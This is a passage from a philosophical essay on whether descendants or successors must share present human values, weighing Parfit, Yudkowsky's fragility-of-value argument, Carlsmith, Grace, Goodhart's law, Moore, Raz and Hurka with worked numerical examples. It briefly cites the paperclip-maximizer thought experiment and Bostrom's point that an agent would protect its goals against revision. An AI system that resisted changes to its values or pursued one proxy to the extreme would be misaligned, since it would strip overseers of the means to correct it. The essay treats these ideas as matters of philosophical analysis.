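A person who cares only about outcomes can behave exactly like someone with a positive λ. Suppose that descendants who share our values have a 70% chance of reaching O = 80 and a 30% chance of reaching only 40, while for descendants with other values the chances are 20% and 80%. The expected O is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 for the descendants who share our values and 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 for the others. Full agreement, which is 10 points of H, raises expected O by 20 points, so someone with λ = 0 will work for agreement as if her λ were 2. The difference shows only when she learns how things will turn out. If she knew for certain that descendants with other values would reach 80 and those who share our values would reach 40, she should immediately favor the descendants with other values.

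Many people would hesitate. A defender of λ = 0 can explain this by suggesting that much of our wish for like-minded descendants began as a subgoal and has come to feel final, as the wish for money does for misers. Similarly, sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, but people now want sex for its own sake, often while avoiding pregnancy. People whose children kept to their ways may have kept allies and influence, and the preference for such children may have lasted longer than the benefit. We also tend to overestimate how many of our aims are final, since it is flattering to have many noble ones. Someone persuaded by this account might become more willing to accept successors who carry on only part of what she is.

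The account of where the feeling came from shouldn't persuade anyone by itself. Nobody concludes from the evolution of sexual desire that lovers only want offspring. If a woman has thought carefully about a future in which the strangers do better than the heirs, and still minds that the strangers don't share her values, then she cares about sharing for its own sake. But the history does give her a reason to distrust a quick answer. In real life, strangers who don't care about our forests are a danger to them, and someone imagining that the forests are safe may still react to the danger.

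Parfit makes a comparison that may move her further. Two people relieve the suffering of others, one out of sympathy and the other because he wants to think of himself as morally good. The sympathetic person seems better, although acting morally seems to be only a means for him. Likewise, an ancestor who wants her descendants to flourish seems more admirable than one who wants them to take after her. But the second ancestor, like the second helper, is rather vain. A woman can hope that people will always be kind to animals, and care about the kindness as well as the animals, without thinking about whether those people resemble her.

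Parfit also does not claim that everyone must treat morality as a means. Someone who judges acts only by outcomes can count right action as part of a good outcome and give it as much weight as she likes. Parfit mentions Cardinal Newman, who believed that the worst agony of all mankind would be less bad than a single minor sin. A person who felt that way about shared values would have a λ so high that no gain in O could make up for losing those values. Few people feel this way, but such a person's ranking would be consistent.

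### Successors with strange aims

Some people's existing values imply a λ of 0. Total utilitarians think the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. On the hedonistic version, a being counts if it can have good or bad experiences, and on the preference version, it counts if it has preferences. On either version, whether it wants what we want makes no difference in itself.

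The members of a civilization might want above all to make paperclips, and be delighted whenever they made one. Utilitarians should count their pleasure, just as they count the pleasure of a man who gets the luxury watch he longs for. Making paperclips looks like an absurd aim to us, but the man's aim isn't obviously worthier. The pleasure of artificial successors would count too if they were conscious, and on the preference version of utilitarianism, satisfying their preferences would perhaps count even if they weren't. Consciousness may not be rare. Many people think that octopuses are conscious, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious and that worm was not, consciousness arose at least twice.

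A total utilitarian also has little reason to rely on present human values to produce good outcomes, because most people aren't utilitarians. They want wild places left as they are, even though many animals suffer there. Successors indifferent to wilderness could conceivably do better by utilitarian standards than successors who share our love of it.

The best reply accepts that only the outcome matters, but argues that happiness produced as a by-product of other aims would be tiny compared with what successors could produce if they set out to create happy lives. For example, suppose there are 10,000 possible aims, and people now have 100 of them, one of which is total happiness. Heirs who keep our aims and divide their resources equally among them devote 1/100 of those resources to happiness. Now suppose that strangers have S aims, picked at random, and also divide their resources equally.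 The chance that happiness is among their aims is S/10,000, and if it is, it gets 1/S of their resources. On average, they devote 1/10,000 of their resources to happiness, a hundredth of the heirs' share.

The factor of a hundred comes from choosing aims at random. Human children grow up among us, and artificial successors that learned from human writings would also have encountered our ideas of what is valuable. Neither would pick their aims at random, though they might not keep ours. Few people, if any, were explicitly utilitarian a thousand years ago, so ordinary generations can gain such a value and presumably lose it. How far the aims of likely successors would differ from ours, and how much value would be lost as a result, are empirical questions.

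The reply also assumes that people get more happiness by aiming at it. The paradox of hedonism seems to conflict with this, but it mostly concerns people's own contentment and close relationships. Engineers who aim at clean water usually get more of it than engineers who don't, and vaccines usually come from people trying to develop them. A total utilitarian may want most people to love their friends and their work without thinking about total happiness, and also want some people to think about it a great deal.

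### Should a hedonist mind the end of hedonism?

A hedonist who cares about everyone's happiness, now and in the future, is a good test of the view because she thinks nothing else matters for its own sake. If only the outcome matters, she should apparently not care whether anyone is still a hedonist in 2400.

The hedonist should first ask what would have ended. People might stop believing that happiness is the *only* good, while still caring about their own happiness and their children's. Most people are already like this, and she has lived among them without despair. Or people might stop caring about happiness for its own sake, as Kate might if she cared only about her books. Or they might stop being happy. On her view, only this last change is bad in itself. If she knew that the others would leave people happier, she should welcome them, even if they made her the last hedonist.

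She usually won't know that, and Parfit gives her a particular reason to worry. He asks what would happen if everybody who judged morality by its results came to believe, for the sake of the results, in some improved version of ordinary morality. That might work well for a time, but circumstances change, and the new morality might begin to increase the risk of nuclear war, for example. Nobody would then revise it for that reason, because nobody would still hold it for the sake of its results. Once "the cord is cut", Parfit writes, the long-term consequences might be much worse. He suggests that a few people should go on believing the old theory as a precaution, and keep evidence of how the others came by their beliefs.

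Some invented numbers show how this affects the hedonist. Let O measure happiness alone. If everyone is a hedonist, people try too hard to be happy and reach 70 whatever happens. If nobody is, they reach 80 while conditions stay favourable, but there is a 30% chance that conditions change and happiness falls to 20 with nobody trying to restore it. The average is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. Having a few hedonists keep watch lowers happiness to 79 in good conditions but lets it recover to 70 in bad ones, so the average is 0.7 × 79 + 0.3 × 70, or about 76. With these figures, the hedonist should want a small number of hedonists in every generation, rather than none or only hedonists.

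The precaution may work less well for descendants than for the people in Parfit's story. There, the watchers can prove that the majority's moral beliefs came from self-deception, which undermines those beliefs. Descendants who grew up caring about competitive sailing did not get their values through self-deception. If a watcher shows them that their grandparents cared about happiness instead, they may find this interesting but still care about sailing. Unless they also care somewhat about happiness, the watchers have nothing to appeal to and would need some power of their own to change anything.

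So a hedonist with λ = 0 can have strong reasons to write books in defence of hedonism, to teach it to her children and to leave money to a hedonist society. These reasons all depend on how happy people would be otherwise. If happiness will rarely come about except among people who value it, as the pessimists about drift believe, she should give the society nearly everything she has. If people would be just as happy without valuing happiness, she should spend the money on something that makes people happy.

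## The view that valued outcomes need people who share the values

The hedonist's decision about her money depended on whether people who don't value happiness would bring it about anyway. Some people think they would not, and think the same about almost everything else we value. They agree that only the outcome matters, so their λ may well be 0. But they expect descendants who don't aim at welfare, knowledge or beauty to produce very little of any of them. They therefore think the capable strangers, who reach O = 80 with H = 0, are possible but extremely unlikely.

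### What the loss of one value could cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gives the best-known statement of this view in his essay *Value is Fragile*. He thinks the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that carries forward human morals in detail, along with the standards by which humans revise them. The *fragility of value* is the claim that a future shaped by values even slightly different from ours would lose most of what we value.

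Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us and enjoy things he cannot imagine. But he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if its makers inherit the values that would lead us to call it wonderful. If they don't, he expects the future to be dull rather than strange. His example is a machine that cares only about paperclips and turns the universe into them.

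His examples are less extreme than the paperclips. Suppose our successors inherit all our values except our dislike of repetition. They work out which experience is best, perhaps an afternoon by a lake with old friends, and repeat it until the stars burn out. They would consider the last afternoon as good as the first, though most of us would think that the millionth added little.

Or suppose the successors want the feelings that go with love and achievement, but don't care whether those feelings match anything real. Each feels that she has made a great discovery, found the perfect partner and helped a friend, but none of it has happened. They live in what the philosopher Robert Nozick called an experience machine, a device that gives people whatever experiences they like. In the last case, the successors make real discoveries but are not conscious, so nobody enjoys the discoveries. Yudkowsky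 says he doesn't know whether this is possible.

He claims only that there is more than one value whose loss, on its own, would ruin the rest, not that every change would do so much damage. He also says that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and that he is mostly giving the conclusion. The three cases are therefore illustrations. They make it plausible that some small omissions would be disastrous, at least to people who share his reactions to them, but not that a typical small change would be.

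### Whether a lost value would come back

Yudkowsky disputes the optimistic view that our successors might recover a missing value because they need it. On that view, boredom presumably evolved because it was useful, so perhaps any mind without it would do badly and disappear. Yudkowsky replies that exploration is useful, but that it differs from wanting novelty for its own sake. He thinks most possible agents would explore until it stopped being useful, then repeat the best thing they had found.

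A simple calculation supports him. A woman who never gets bored will eat 10,000 dinners in restaurants, whose quality varies at random between 0 and 1. She plans to try *n* of them once and then eat at the best one for the rest of her life. The dinners she spends exploring are worth 1/2 on average, and the best of *n* restaurants is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so she can expect a total of

*n*/2 + (10,000 − *n*) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

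This is largest when *n* is about 140, so she should spend 1.4% of her dinners exploring. If she had a million dinners, she should try about 1,400 restaurants, or 0.14%. The longer her future, the smaller the share of it that contains any variety. Somebody who liked novelty for its own sake would keep trying new places after that, even if some dinners were worse.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with some science, so even successors with very odd aims would make discoveries for a while. They would stop when a further discovery was no longer worth the resources it required. It matters a great deal to us whether that would happen after a century or a billion years, but we can't tell from this reasoning.

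Another hope is that intelligent successors would notice that their values were mistaken. An anti-realist cannot rely on this, because she doesn't believe there is any independent fact for them to notice. If the paperclip machine considered whether to start caring about music, it would decide based on how many paperclips would result. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to explain why agents protect their goals.

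The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that much of the case for pessimism rests on anti-realism, although pessimists seldom name it. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he quotes Yudkowsky on a difference between beliefs and aims. Someone with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and the failures push her towards the truth. Nothing comparable pushes a person or machine with unusual final aims towards ours. Anti-realism does not determine how much weight our present values give to our descendants sharing them, but it removes one reason to expect a high O. A realist who thought that clever people tend to discover moral truths could hope that descendants who drifted away from those truths would eventually return to them.

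If everyone who cares about a thing is gone, nobody will try to restore it once it is lost. Parfit had a similar worry about people who forget why they adopted their morality, but in his case a few people who still believed the original reasons could keep watch, while in the future Yudkowsky fears no such people remain.

### Valuable by-products

Yudkowsky argues that valuable things exist because somebody who values them acts to create them, which he sums up as "no free lunch." This is too strong as a general claim. The Alps are beautiful, though nobody made them for their beauty, and natural selection, which has no aims, produced consciousness, friendship and curiosity.

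A defender can answer that it is no coincidence that we love friendship, because the process that produced friendship also produced us. Had that process gone differently, it would have produced other things, and perhaps creatures who loved those. This answer works better for friendship than for the Alps, but it explains why our good luck in the past is weak evidence about successors whose aims come from somewhere else.

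The better version of the claim is that successors who don't share our values would produce only a tiny amount of what we value, as a by-product. The reply to the total utilitarian makes this point about happiness, and this version extends it to everything else we value. Suppose our successors want to make as many copies as possible of some object, and the objects happen to be conscious and mildly enjoy existing. We would count that enjoyment as good. But our successors chose the design for their own purposes, and very few of the designs that serve those purposes are likely to be anywhere near the best for enjoyment.

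Suppose a tonne of material yields 1 unit of welfare when someone uses it to create welfare, and 1/1,000 of a unit when welfare is a by-product of another use. Successors who used all the material for other purposes would then create only as much welfare as people with our values would create from a thousandth of it. A 1% chance that people with our values will control everything therefore has ten times the expected welfare of a certainty that those successors will, because 0.01 × 1 is ten times 0.001.

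This argument depends on the ratio of a thousand, which is invented. The ratio might be far larger for machines that need nothing we need, but it is surely smaller for human descendants, since they will have to eat, stay fairly healthy and cooperate, whatever else they want. By-products are large when the thing we value is a means to what other people want. The competitive singers, for example, don't love music, but they sing superbly because they can't win otherwise. The argument also assumes that we don't care whether our successors get what they want. Someone with a different idea of a good successor might be glad when they succeed, and would then value their success directly, without needing to look for welfare among the by-products.

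A future in which nobody aims at what we value could also still contain a good deal of it. A wild valley can survive for centuries among people who don't care about it, as long as they don't want the land. The future would contain almost none of what we value only if our successors had other uses for nearly everything. That seems likely if they want as much as possible of something, and much less likely if a limited amount would satisfy them.

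Some values can be fulfilled even if no one holds them, because they only require something to be absent. A universe of nothing but paperclips or bare rock would fulfill a doctor's wish for there to be no malaria, and would satisfy a person who cared only about preventing suffering. The claim that valued outcomes need people who share the values is most plausible for goods that need many conditions at once, such as discovery, friendship and a varied life. These are mostly what people have in mind when they hope for a good future.

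### Standards that agree until somebody pursues one to the extreme

In Yudkowsky's cases, the successors completely lack one of our values. It would be more worrying if successors with slightly different versions of all our values also produced bad outcomes. Carlsmith looks for a general argument that they would, and the closest he finds comes from work on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

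For example, pupils who learn more generally get higher test scores, so parents who care about learning and parents who care about scores will usually choose the same school. Now suppose a head teacher does everything that could raise scores. She drills her pupils in past papers, drops art and music, sends weak pupils away before the exam and steals the questions. Her school gets the highest scores in the country, but its pupils know less than they did before. The parents' two standards had agreed only because nobody had looked for schools where they would disagree.

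Carlsmith considers the same thing on a much larger scale. A slightly wrong standard may agree with the true one about all the options that people normally choose between. But a successor with enormous power can search a far larger range for the option that scores highest on the wrong standard. The two standards may not agree at all over that range, in which case the winning option would be no better by the true standard than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to us. Carlsmith calls this argument imprecise and does not think it proves that a standard must be exactly right. It does not explain when and why the two standards stop agreeing.

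He borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the trains follow the same route. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, in opposite directions. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Their theories agree about everyday cases partly because people built them to fit those cases. Taken to the extreme, Alexander suggests, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious belief would have people singing hymns forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Few utilitarians or believers would accept these descriptions of their goals, but the two groups would presumably want to do very different things with a galaxy.

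### An example with two goods

An example with two goods shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide between welfare (*x*) and discovery (*y*). We rank futures by √(*xy*), so a future needs some of both to be worth anything. The best division is 50/50, which is worth √(50 × 50) = 50.

One line of successors cares about both goods but slightly more about welfare. They maximize

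0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln *y*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each further unit of a good count for less than the one before. Moving a little from discovery to welfare gains them 0.6/*x* and costs them 0.4/*y* per unit, so they stop when the two are equal, at 60/40. By our ranking, that is worth √2,400, or about 49. Their values differ from ours, and we lose only 2%.

Another line of successors gives the two goods the same weights but maximizes

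0.6*x* + 0.4*y*.

For them, moving a unit from discovery to welfare gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, however little discovery remains. They have no reason to stop before all 100 units are in welfare and none in discovery, which is worth √0 = 0 to us.

The two lines would be hard to tell apart in ordinary life. If their society produced 20 units of each good and someone proposed a way to get 25 of one and 22 of the other, both lines would vote for it, and so would we. They would disagree only when they had to give up one good to get more of the other, and the disagreement would become serious only if they could keep making that trade for a long time.

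The table also includes successors between these two and beyond them. Powers such as *x*^0.9 describe people for whom each extra unit of a good matters a little less than the one before.

| What the successors maximize | Division they choose | Worth by √(*xy*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln *y* | 60/40 | 49 |
| 0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y* | 90/10 | 30 |
| 0.6*x*^0.5 + 0.4*y*^0.5 | 69/31 | 46 |
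| 0.6*x*^0.9 + 0.4*y*^0.9 | 98/2 | 13 |
| 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* | 100/0 | 0 |
| 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* | 100/0 | 0 |

In the second row, successors who give discovery only a tenth of the weight keep 60% of what we could have had, while in the last row, successors whose weights are almost exactly ours keep nothing. The word "slightly" in the statement of fragility is therefore ambiguous, because the last successors are closest to us in their weights but furthest from us in what they do when they have to choose. The loss depends on whether successors think one good can fully replace another, and on how quickly they have enough of each.

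How much is lost when one value disappears also depends on how we rank futures. Ranking them by √(*xy*) gives no credit to a world full of welfare but without any discovery. If we thought the two goods could replace each other completely and ranked futures by (*x* + *y*)/2, every division would be worth 50, so the division wouldn't matter. Most people are probably somewhere in between. A ranking by (*x* + *y*)/4 + √(*xy*)/2 also gives 50 for an equal division, but it gives 25 for 100/0. Carlsmith says he is no fan of experience machines, but he would still give up a lot to get a universe full of bliss instead of one full of paperclips. Someone who agrees with him should not say that losing one value would leave nothing.

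The loss also depends on how hard the successors optimize. Suppose the line that maximizes 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* inherits an equal division and changes it gradually. When they have moved half of the discovery budget, the division is 75/25, which is still worth 43 to us. At 90/10 it is worth 30, and at 99/1 about 10. Most of the loss comes when they remove the last few units of discovery. If laziness, attachment to old universities, or internal disputes keep them from finishing, we lose rather little.

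### Errors that learners make

The researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, objects that Yudkowsky has picked a very particular kind of small difference, since in each of his cases the successors have lost an entire value. She argues that one could show in the same way that human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose does not look like a face at all. But when computer systems learn to draw faces from photographs, almost all the portraits they produce look normal, and none lacks a nose.

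Her comparison fits human descendants even better than it fits machines. Children learn their parents' values from thousands of occasions, rather than from a list that might leave one out, and their mistakes are usually ones of emphasis. It would be strange if a child learned to care about music, friends and honesty but never picked up any dislike of doing the same thing for ever.

Yudkowsky makes a broader claim that doesn't depend on the special cases. According to Carlsmith, he thinks that if we wrote an exact definition of worthwhile happiness as a short computer file and then changed the file at random, what a machine produced by following it would quickly lose value. That may well be true of files, since a random change to a computer program usually breaks it. But values that people pass on by example don't change in that way, and Grace argues that how values change matters.

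The analogy with faces has a weakness, though. A system that draws faces is built to produce a typical one. When engineers instead search for the image to which a face-recognizing program responds most strongly, they often get strange patterns that no human would call a face. Searching for the highest score leads away from the examples the program learned from, to images where its responses are less reliable.

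So Grace's objection works for descendants who imitate but is weaker for those who maximize. If people in the two-goods society have grown up with divisions between 45/55 and 55/45, and go on doing roughly what their parents did, the outcome is worth at least 49.7 out of 50, whatever formula describes their values. Most people live more like this than like the head teacher. They keep a festival going about as well as their grandparents did, without thinking to hold as many festivals as possible. It is harder to say whether powerful successors would do the same, and people who think value is fragile generally expect that somebody will end up maximizing.

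### Other people and later selves

If small differences in values are so dangerous, it is not obvious why we should trust other people. Carlsmith has friends who would happily accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. He thinks a fair number of people hold such views, though he admits that he moves in unusual circles. By Yudkowsky's account, these people would destroy nearly everything of value if they got their way, so relative to him they are much like the paperclip machine.

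People can be alike in almost every respect and still want opposite futures. Classical and negative utilitarians read the same books and make similar arguments, but classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, with suffering counted against it, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Given control of the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, and negative utilitarians might prefer it to be empty. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which kind of pleasure was best, and each faction would then regard the others' universe as a waste. Two equally selfish people also want different outcomes, because each wants good things for themselves.

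The usual answer is that human beings have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, and would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People are certainly more like each other than like a machine, but the argument from extremes does not specify how much likeness is enough. Carlsmith also points out that human minds, like the artificial minds that worry Yudkowsky, have many conflicting impulses, and that how a person resolves them may depend on accidents.

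The same suspicion can extend to one's own future self. A woman's values may change slightly and for good after she reads a book, falls in love or even has indigestion. If only exactly the right values will do, she should not trust the person she will be next year. Carlsmith follows this reasoning to the conclusion that the only safe ruler of the universe is one person at the present moment. He does not attribute this view to Yudkowsky, who has some trust in human beings. But he argues that several of the premises lead toward it, and that anyone who wants to stop earlier has to say which premise she rejects or what extra fact about people she relies on.

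The conclusion is a particular problem for someone who wants us to pass on our values, because teachers and parents never produce exact copies. If value were so fragile that small differences ruined everything, even heirs who shared our values as completely as people ever do would bring about almost nothing we value, and we would gain little by teaching them. Passing on values is worth the effort only if approximate copies are good enough. But the less exact the copies need to be, the more drift we can accept. A pessimist therefore needs value to be fragile to an intermediate degree, so that our heirs' ordinary misunderstandings do little harm and the strangers' differences do a great deal. That could be true, but it is a much more specific claim than the one in Yudkowsky's essay, and the argument from extremes doesn't support it by itself.

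A reader of Carlsmith's essay concluded instead that something in the argument must be wrong. Every child born adds a person whose values differ somewhat from ours and reduces our share of the world's power. If people with other values were as bad for us as the argument suggests, we should be sorry that the world has eight billion people instead of 800 million, and hardly anyone is. A pessimist can reply that none of the eight billion is about to take control of everything, so the comparison shows only that other people are harmless while they keep each other in check.

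### A share of the power

Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from this assumption of total control. It is a severe test to judge people by what the universe would be like if each of them became all-powerful and reshaped it to fit a consistent set of aims. Our societies have relied partly on common norms, and partly on laws, rivals and divided powers that keep anyone from becoming a dictator, so they have never needed everyone to pass this test. Even with total control, he suspects, many people would create a far better universe than one filled with paperclips.

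A balance of power is not enough if none of the participants care about what we value. Many rival machines, some making staples and others thumbtacks, would make the universe more varied but not much better. Creating many different successors in the hope that one will share our values doesn't help much either. Carlsmith notes that if the target is tiny, throwing more badly aimed darts at it makes little difference. He concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but don't need to rule.

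The two-goods example shows how much a modest share might achieve. Suppose people with our values control only 10 of the 100 units, and their successors put the other 90 into welfare. Seeing that there is already plenty of welfare, the minority spend all 10 units on discovery. The outcome is worth 30 by our ranking, so a tenth of the resources has secured 60% of the value of the best possible outcome. Even a minority with 1 unit would raise the total value from 0 to about 10. Small shares can add this much because a world that lacks one essential good is worth very little until someone supplies it.

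The minority does worse if the majority makes paperclips. The minority then has to provide both goods from its 10 units, and the best it can do is spend 5 on each, which is worth 5. So we need only a few people who share our values if the others bring about most of what we value and neglect only part of it, but if the others bring about none of it, the minority can secure no more than its own share.

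## The view that being valued is part of the good

If most people neglect discovery, a minority who care about it can still supply it, because a discovery is worth much the same to us whoever funds it. Nobody can supply other people with friendship in this way. Someone who thinks friendship important can introduce two neighbours who feel nothing for each other and cook them dinner, but they won't be friends until they care about each other, because friendship consists mostly of that caring.

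Friendship is a *valuer-dependent good*, one that exists only where someone cares in a certain way. People who think only the outcome matters and those who think value is fragile both treat our descendants' caring as a cause of good outcomes, but disagree about how much depends on it. On a third view, caring is itself part of a good outcome, so a future of indifferent people would lack something we value however well everything else went. One argument for this view appeals to particular goods, such as friendship, worship or beauty. Scheffler argues from valuing in general, because someone who values a thing nearly always wants it to last, and after her death only other people can look after it.

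### What each good needs

The table lists some goods that most people value and shows how each applies to the competitive singers, who sing superbly to win but are not moved by any melody.

| Good | What it needs from people alive later | Do the singers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasure** | Someone who feels it | Yes, when they win or eat well |
| **Knowledge** | Someone who understands | Yes, at least about lungs, diet and harmony |
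| **Beauty** | Disputed: perhaps nothing, perhaps someone who responds to it | They make it, but none of them responds to it |
| **Friendship** | At least two people who care about each other | Yes, unless rivalry has driven it out |
| **Virtue** | Someone who cares about others, or about acting well | Only if they care about more than winning |
| **Worship** | People who revere what they worship | No, if a Mass is only a contest piece |
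| **An artistic tradition** | People who care about the art and teach it to others | They pass on the technique, but not the love of music |

People can feel pleasure without thinking that pleasure matters. A puritan who disapproves of comfort can still enjoy a hot bath. Some philosophers hold that an experience is a pleasure only if the person having it likes it for its own sake, but the puritan can like the bath in this way without sharing any of our values. Knowledge requires someone who knows, so a library that nobody can read contains at most the means to knowledge. But that person doesn't have to value knowledge for its own sake. A student who learns anatomy only to earn a surgeon's salary still knows anatomy.

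Friendship requires people to care about each other, but not to value friendship itself. Two old men who play cards every Thursday may never have asked whether friendship is valuable. One of them might even think, as some monks have, that particular friendships distract people from higher things. He would still have a friend, though he would not share the value behind our hope that there will always be friendships.

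Virtue comes closer to requiring shared values. A nurse is kind only if she cares how her patients feel, and that concern is one of our own central values. Worship requires even more, because unbelievers who sing a hymn aren't worshipping. How much more depends on what the person judging wants. A devout Catholic may want people to go on worshipping her God, while a secular admirer of religion may be content if people revere something.

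These goods complicate the simple formula, in which O measures how far the objects of our values come about and H how far people still hold those values. Suppose that friendship, virtue, worship and artistic traditions make up 30 of the 100 points of O. Strangers who care about nobody, and about nothing that we care about, can then reach at most 70, not the 80 assigned to the capable strangers. The faithful heirs, with O = 40 and H = 10, would tie with them at λ = 3 instead of 4. But strangers who love their friends and are kind to their children could still reach 80. Because they share some of our concern for people, their H should be perhaps 2 instead of 0, which raises the tie to λ = 5, since 40 + 50 = 80 + 10. Descendants need a few particular kinds of caring to have the goods on the list, and they could have most of these while disagreeing with us about music, wilderness, politics and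 God.

### Moore's two worlds

Philosophers disagree about beauty more than about anything else in the table. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth. He thought that even if no human being ever saw or could see either world, it would be better for the beautiful one to exist, and that we should do what we could to produce it instead of the ugly one.

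Moore was answering his teacher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that nobody would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. The two agreed on much else. Hurka (2003) notes in *Moore in the Middle* that the reviewer for the journal *Mind* thought Sidgwick's influence was visible throughout Moore's book.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore was a realist, so he took himself to be asking which world *is* better. An anti-realist has to ask instead which world she *wants* to exist, given that nobody will see it. If she prefers the beautiful one, her values include beauty that nobody responds to. If she is indifferent, they don't, and neither reaction is a mistake about the facts.

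Her reaction may mislead her, though. She has to picture the worlds to compare them, and picturing a mountain range is rather like looking at one. She may prefer the first world because she enjoys the picture, even though nobody in the example sees either world. She could try a case that is harder to picture, such as a pattern on a distant planet in colours that no creature can see. Moore's comparison also involves no sacrifice. Someone who mildly prefers the beautiful world might not give up a single afternoon, or one concert with an audience, to bring it about.

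Later in the same book, Moore himself agreed with Sidgwick that the mere existence of something beautiful has negligible value compared with somebody's awareness of it. He explained this with his idea of an "organic unity", a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a fine painting in a sealed vault might be worth 1 and a person's rapture over a blank wall 2, while the same rapture over the painting might be worth 50. In *Ethics* (1912) he moved further towards Sidgwick and was inclined to think that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

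On these figures, the singers' music is worth 1 where it could be worth 50. A person who agrees with the later Moore can therefore rank their future well below one with appreciative listeners, even if she thinks that only the outcome matters and sets λ at 0. The 49-point difference is in O, because she values music that moves people, which the singers don't have. But to supply those points, listeners must respond to music and need not think it important. Someone who cares mainly about data but sometimes stops at an open window to hear a choir would be enough.

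For some people, beauty also differs from the wild valley. A woman may want the valley to stay wild whether or not anyone loves it, and yet think that a symphony nobody responds to is just noise, since symphonies, unlike the valley, are made for an audience.

### Values that depend on a practice

In *The Practice of Value* (2003), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that certain values exist only if social practices sustain them or have done so in the past. Before chess existed, nobody could play a brilliant game of it, even if a child moving carved figures on a chequered floor happened to produce the right positions. Opera is another example, because someone who hears one with no idea what singers and composers are trying to do will miss most of what is good about it. Raz made exceptions for some simpler goods, including sensory pleasures and the beauty of a sunset.

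The words "or have been" matter for descendants because Raz thought that once a practice has brought a value into existence, the value remains even if the practice dies. If the last opera house closes in 2200, *The Marriage of Figaro* will still be a fine opera in 2500, and a student who finds the score and learns the conventions can come to appreciate it. But he also thought there would be little point in values that nobody could appreciate.

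Raz was not an anti-realist, but an anti-realist can use much of what he says. She cares about opera now, so she can rank *Figaro* highly in any year, just as she can the valley. If she also wants people to perform and enjoy it, she needs descendants who keep up the practice, or who at least keep the scores, recordings and letters from which somebody could revive it. An archive costs less than an opera house and does not require anyone to love opera in the meantime. The data-lovers, who have turned the concert halls into archives, might be better at keeping a revival possible than people who love a few operas and throw the rest away.

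A practice also changes as people continue it. An admirer of Handel in 1730 would probably have disliked much of Wagner, and a rule that operas must keep pleasing people with the tastes of 1730 might well have ended the art. So those who want a practice to survive usually have to accept that later practitioners will judge by different standards, but they may still object to some changes. If the competitive singers come to award points only for speed and high notes, their repertoire may consist of scales after two centuries, and their practice, though descended from ours, will contain little of what we valued in it.

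### Loving what is good

Nothing so far gives weight to holding values for its own sake, but Thomas Hurka's theory of virtue gives a reason to do so. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), he argues that if something is good, loving it for its own sake is also good. Someone can love a good by wanting it, working for it or taking pleasure in it. If knowledge is good, then curiosity is a further good, in addition to whatever the curious person finds out. Similarly, it is good to hate evil and evil to love it.

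An anti-realist can share this view because of her own values. She might want people to be healthy, and also admire people who want others to be healthy and be glad if there were more of them. Her λ is then above 0, because she values her descendants' love of good things apart from its effects. But an anti-realist need not care about this, and the doctor who fought malaria may well not.

Hurka adds that an attitude is always worth less than its object. The claim is most convincing for pain. Suppose a man breaks his leg and his friend feels compassion for him. If the compassion were better than the pain is bad, the accident would have made things better overall, which hardly anyone believes. Similarly, people would rather have a healthy population that takes health for granted than a sick one that thinks about it constantly.

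Other cases are less clear. If Moore was right about beauty, appreciating a painting is worth far more than the painting. A mother's delight in her daughter's first drawing of a horse also seems to matter more than the drawing. Hurka's defender could reply that the delight seems to matter so much because it is good as a pleasure and as part of her love for the child. That reply may work for the drawing, but it is harder to see how it would work for Moore's painting. The claim faces a further difficulty when many people value the same thing, because it compares only a single attitude with its object. If one person's love of a cathedral is worth a thousandth as much as the cathedral, a million people's love may be worth a thousand times as much.

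But if the claim also held for totals, the faithful heirs' love of their goods would be worth less than the goods themselves, which are worth 40 points. Their future would then be worth less than 80, which the capable strangers reach without any love. In the formula, 10λ < 40, so λ would be below 4 and the strangers' future would always be worth more. More generally, heirs who love what they have could never outrank strangers who produce at least twice as much.

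The heirs may also love things they lack. The hungry music-lovers grieve for the instruments they burned, and on Hurka's theory grief for a lost good is a way of loving it. If their love extends to every good they hope for or miss, its worth can be as much as the full 100 points. Then λ can be anything up to 10, and the heirs may win after all. And if many people's love adds up as in the case of the cathedral, Hurka's claim sets no limit on λ. So even if the claim is true, it rules out a high λ only if love of absent goods counts for little and many people's love of the same thing doesn't simply add up.

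### Wanting what we value to last

Scheffler argues from valuing in general. In an interview with the magazine 3:AM, he explained that he has not tried to say what value is, only what it is for someone to value something. An anti-realist can therefore easily use his argument, since she can accept his account of valuing without believing in values that exist beyond people's attitudes.

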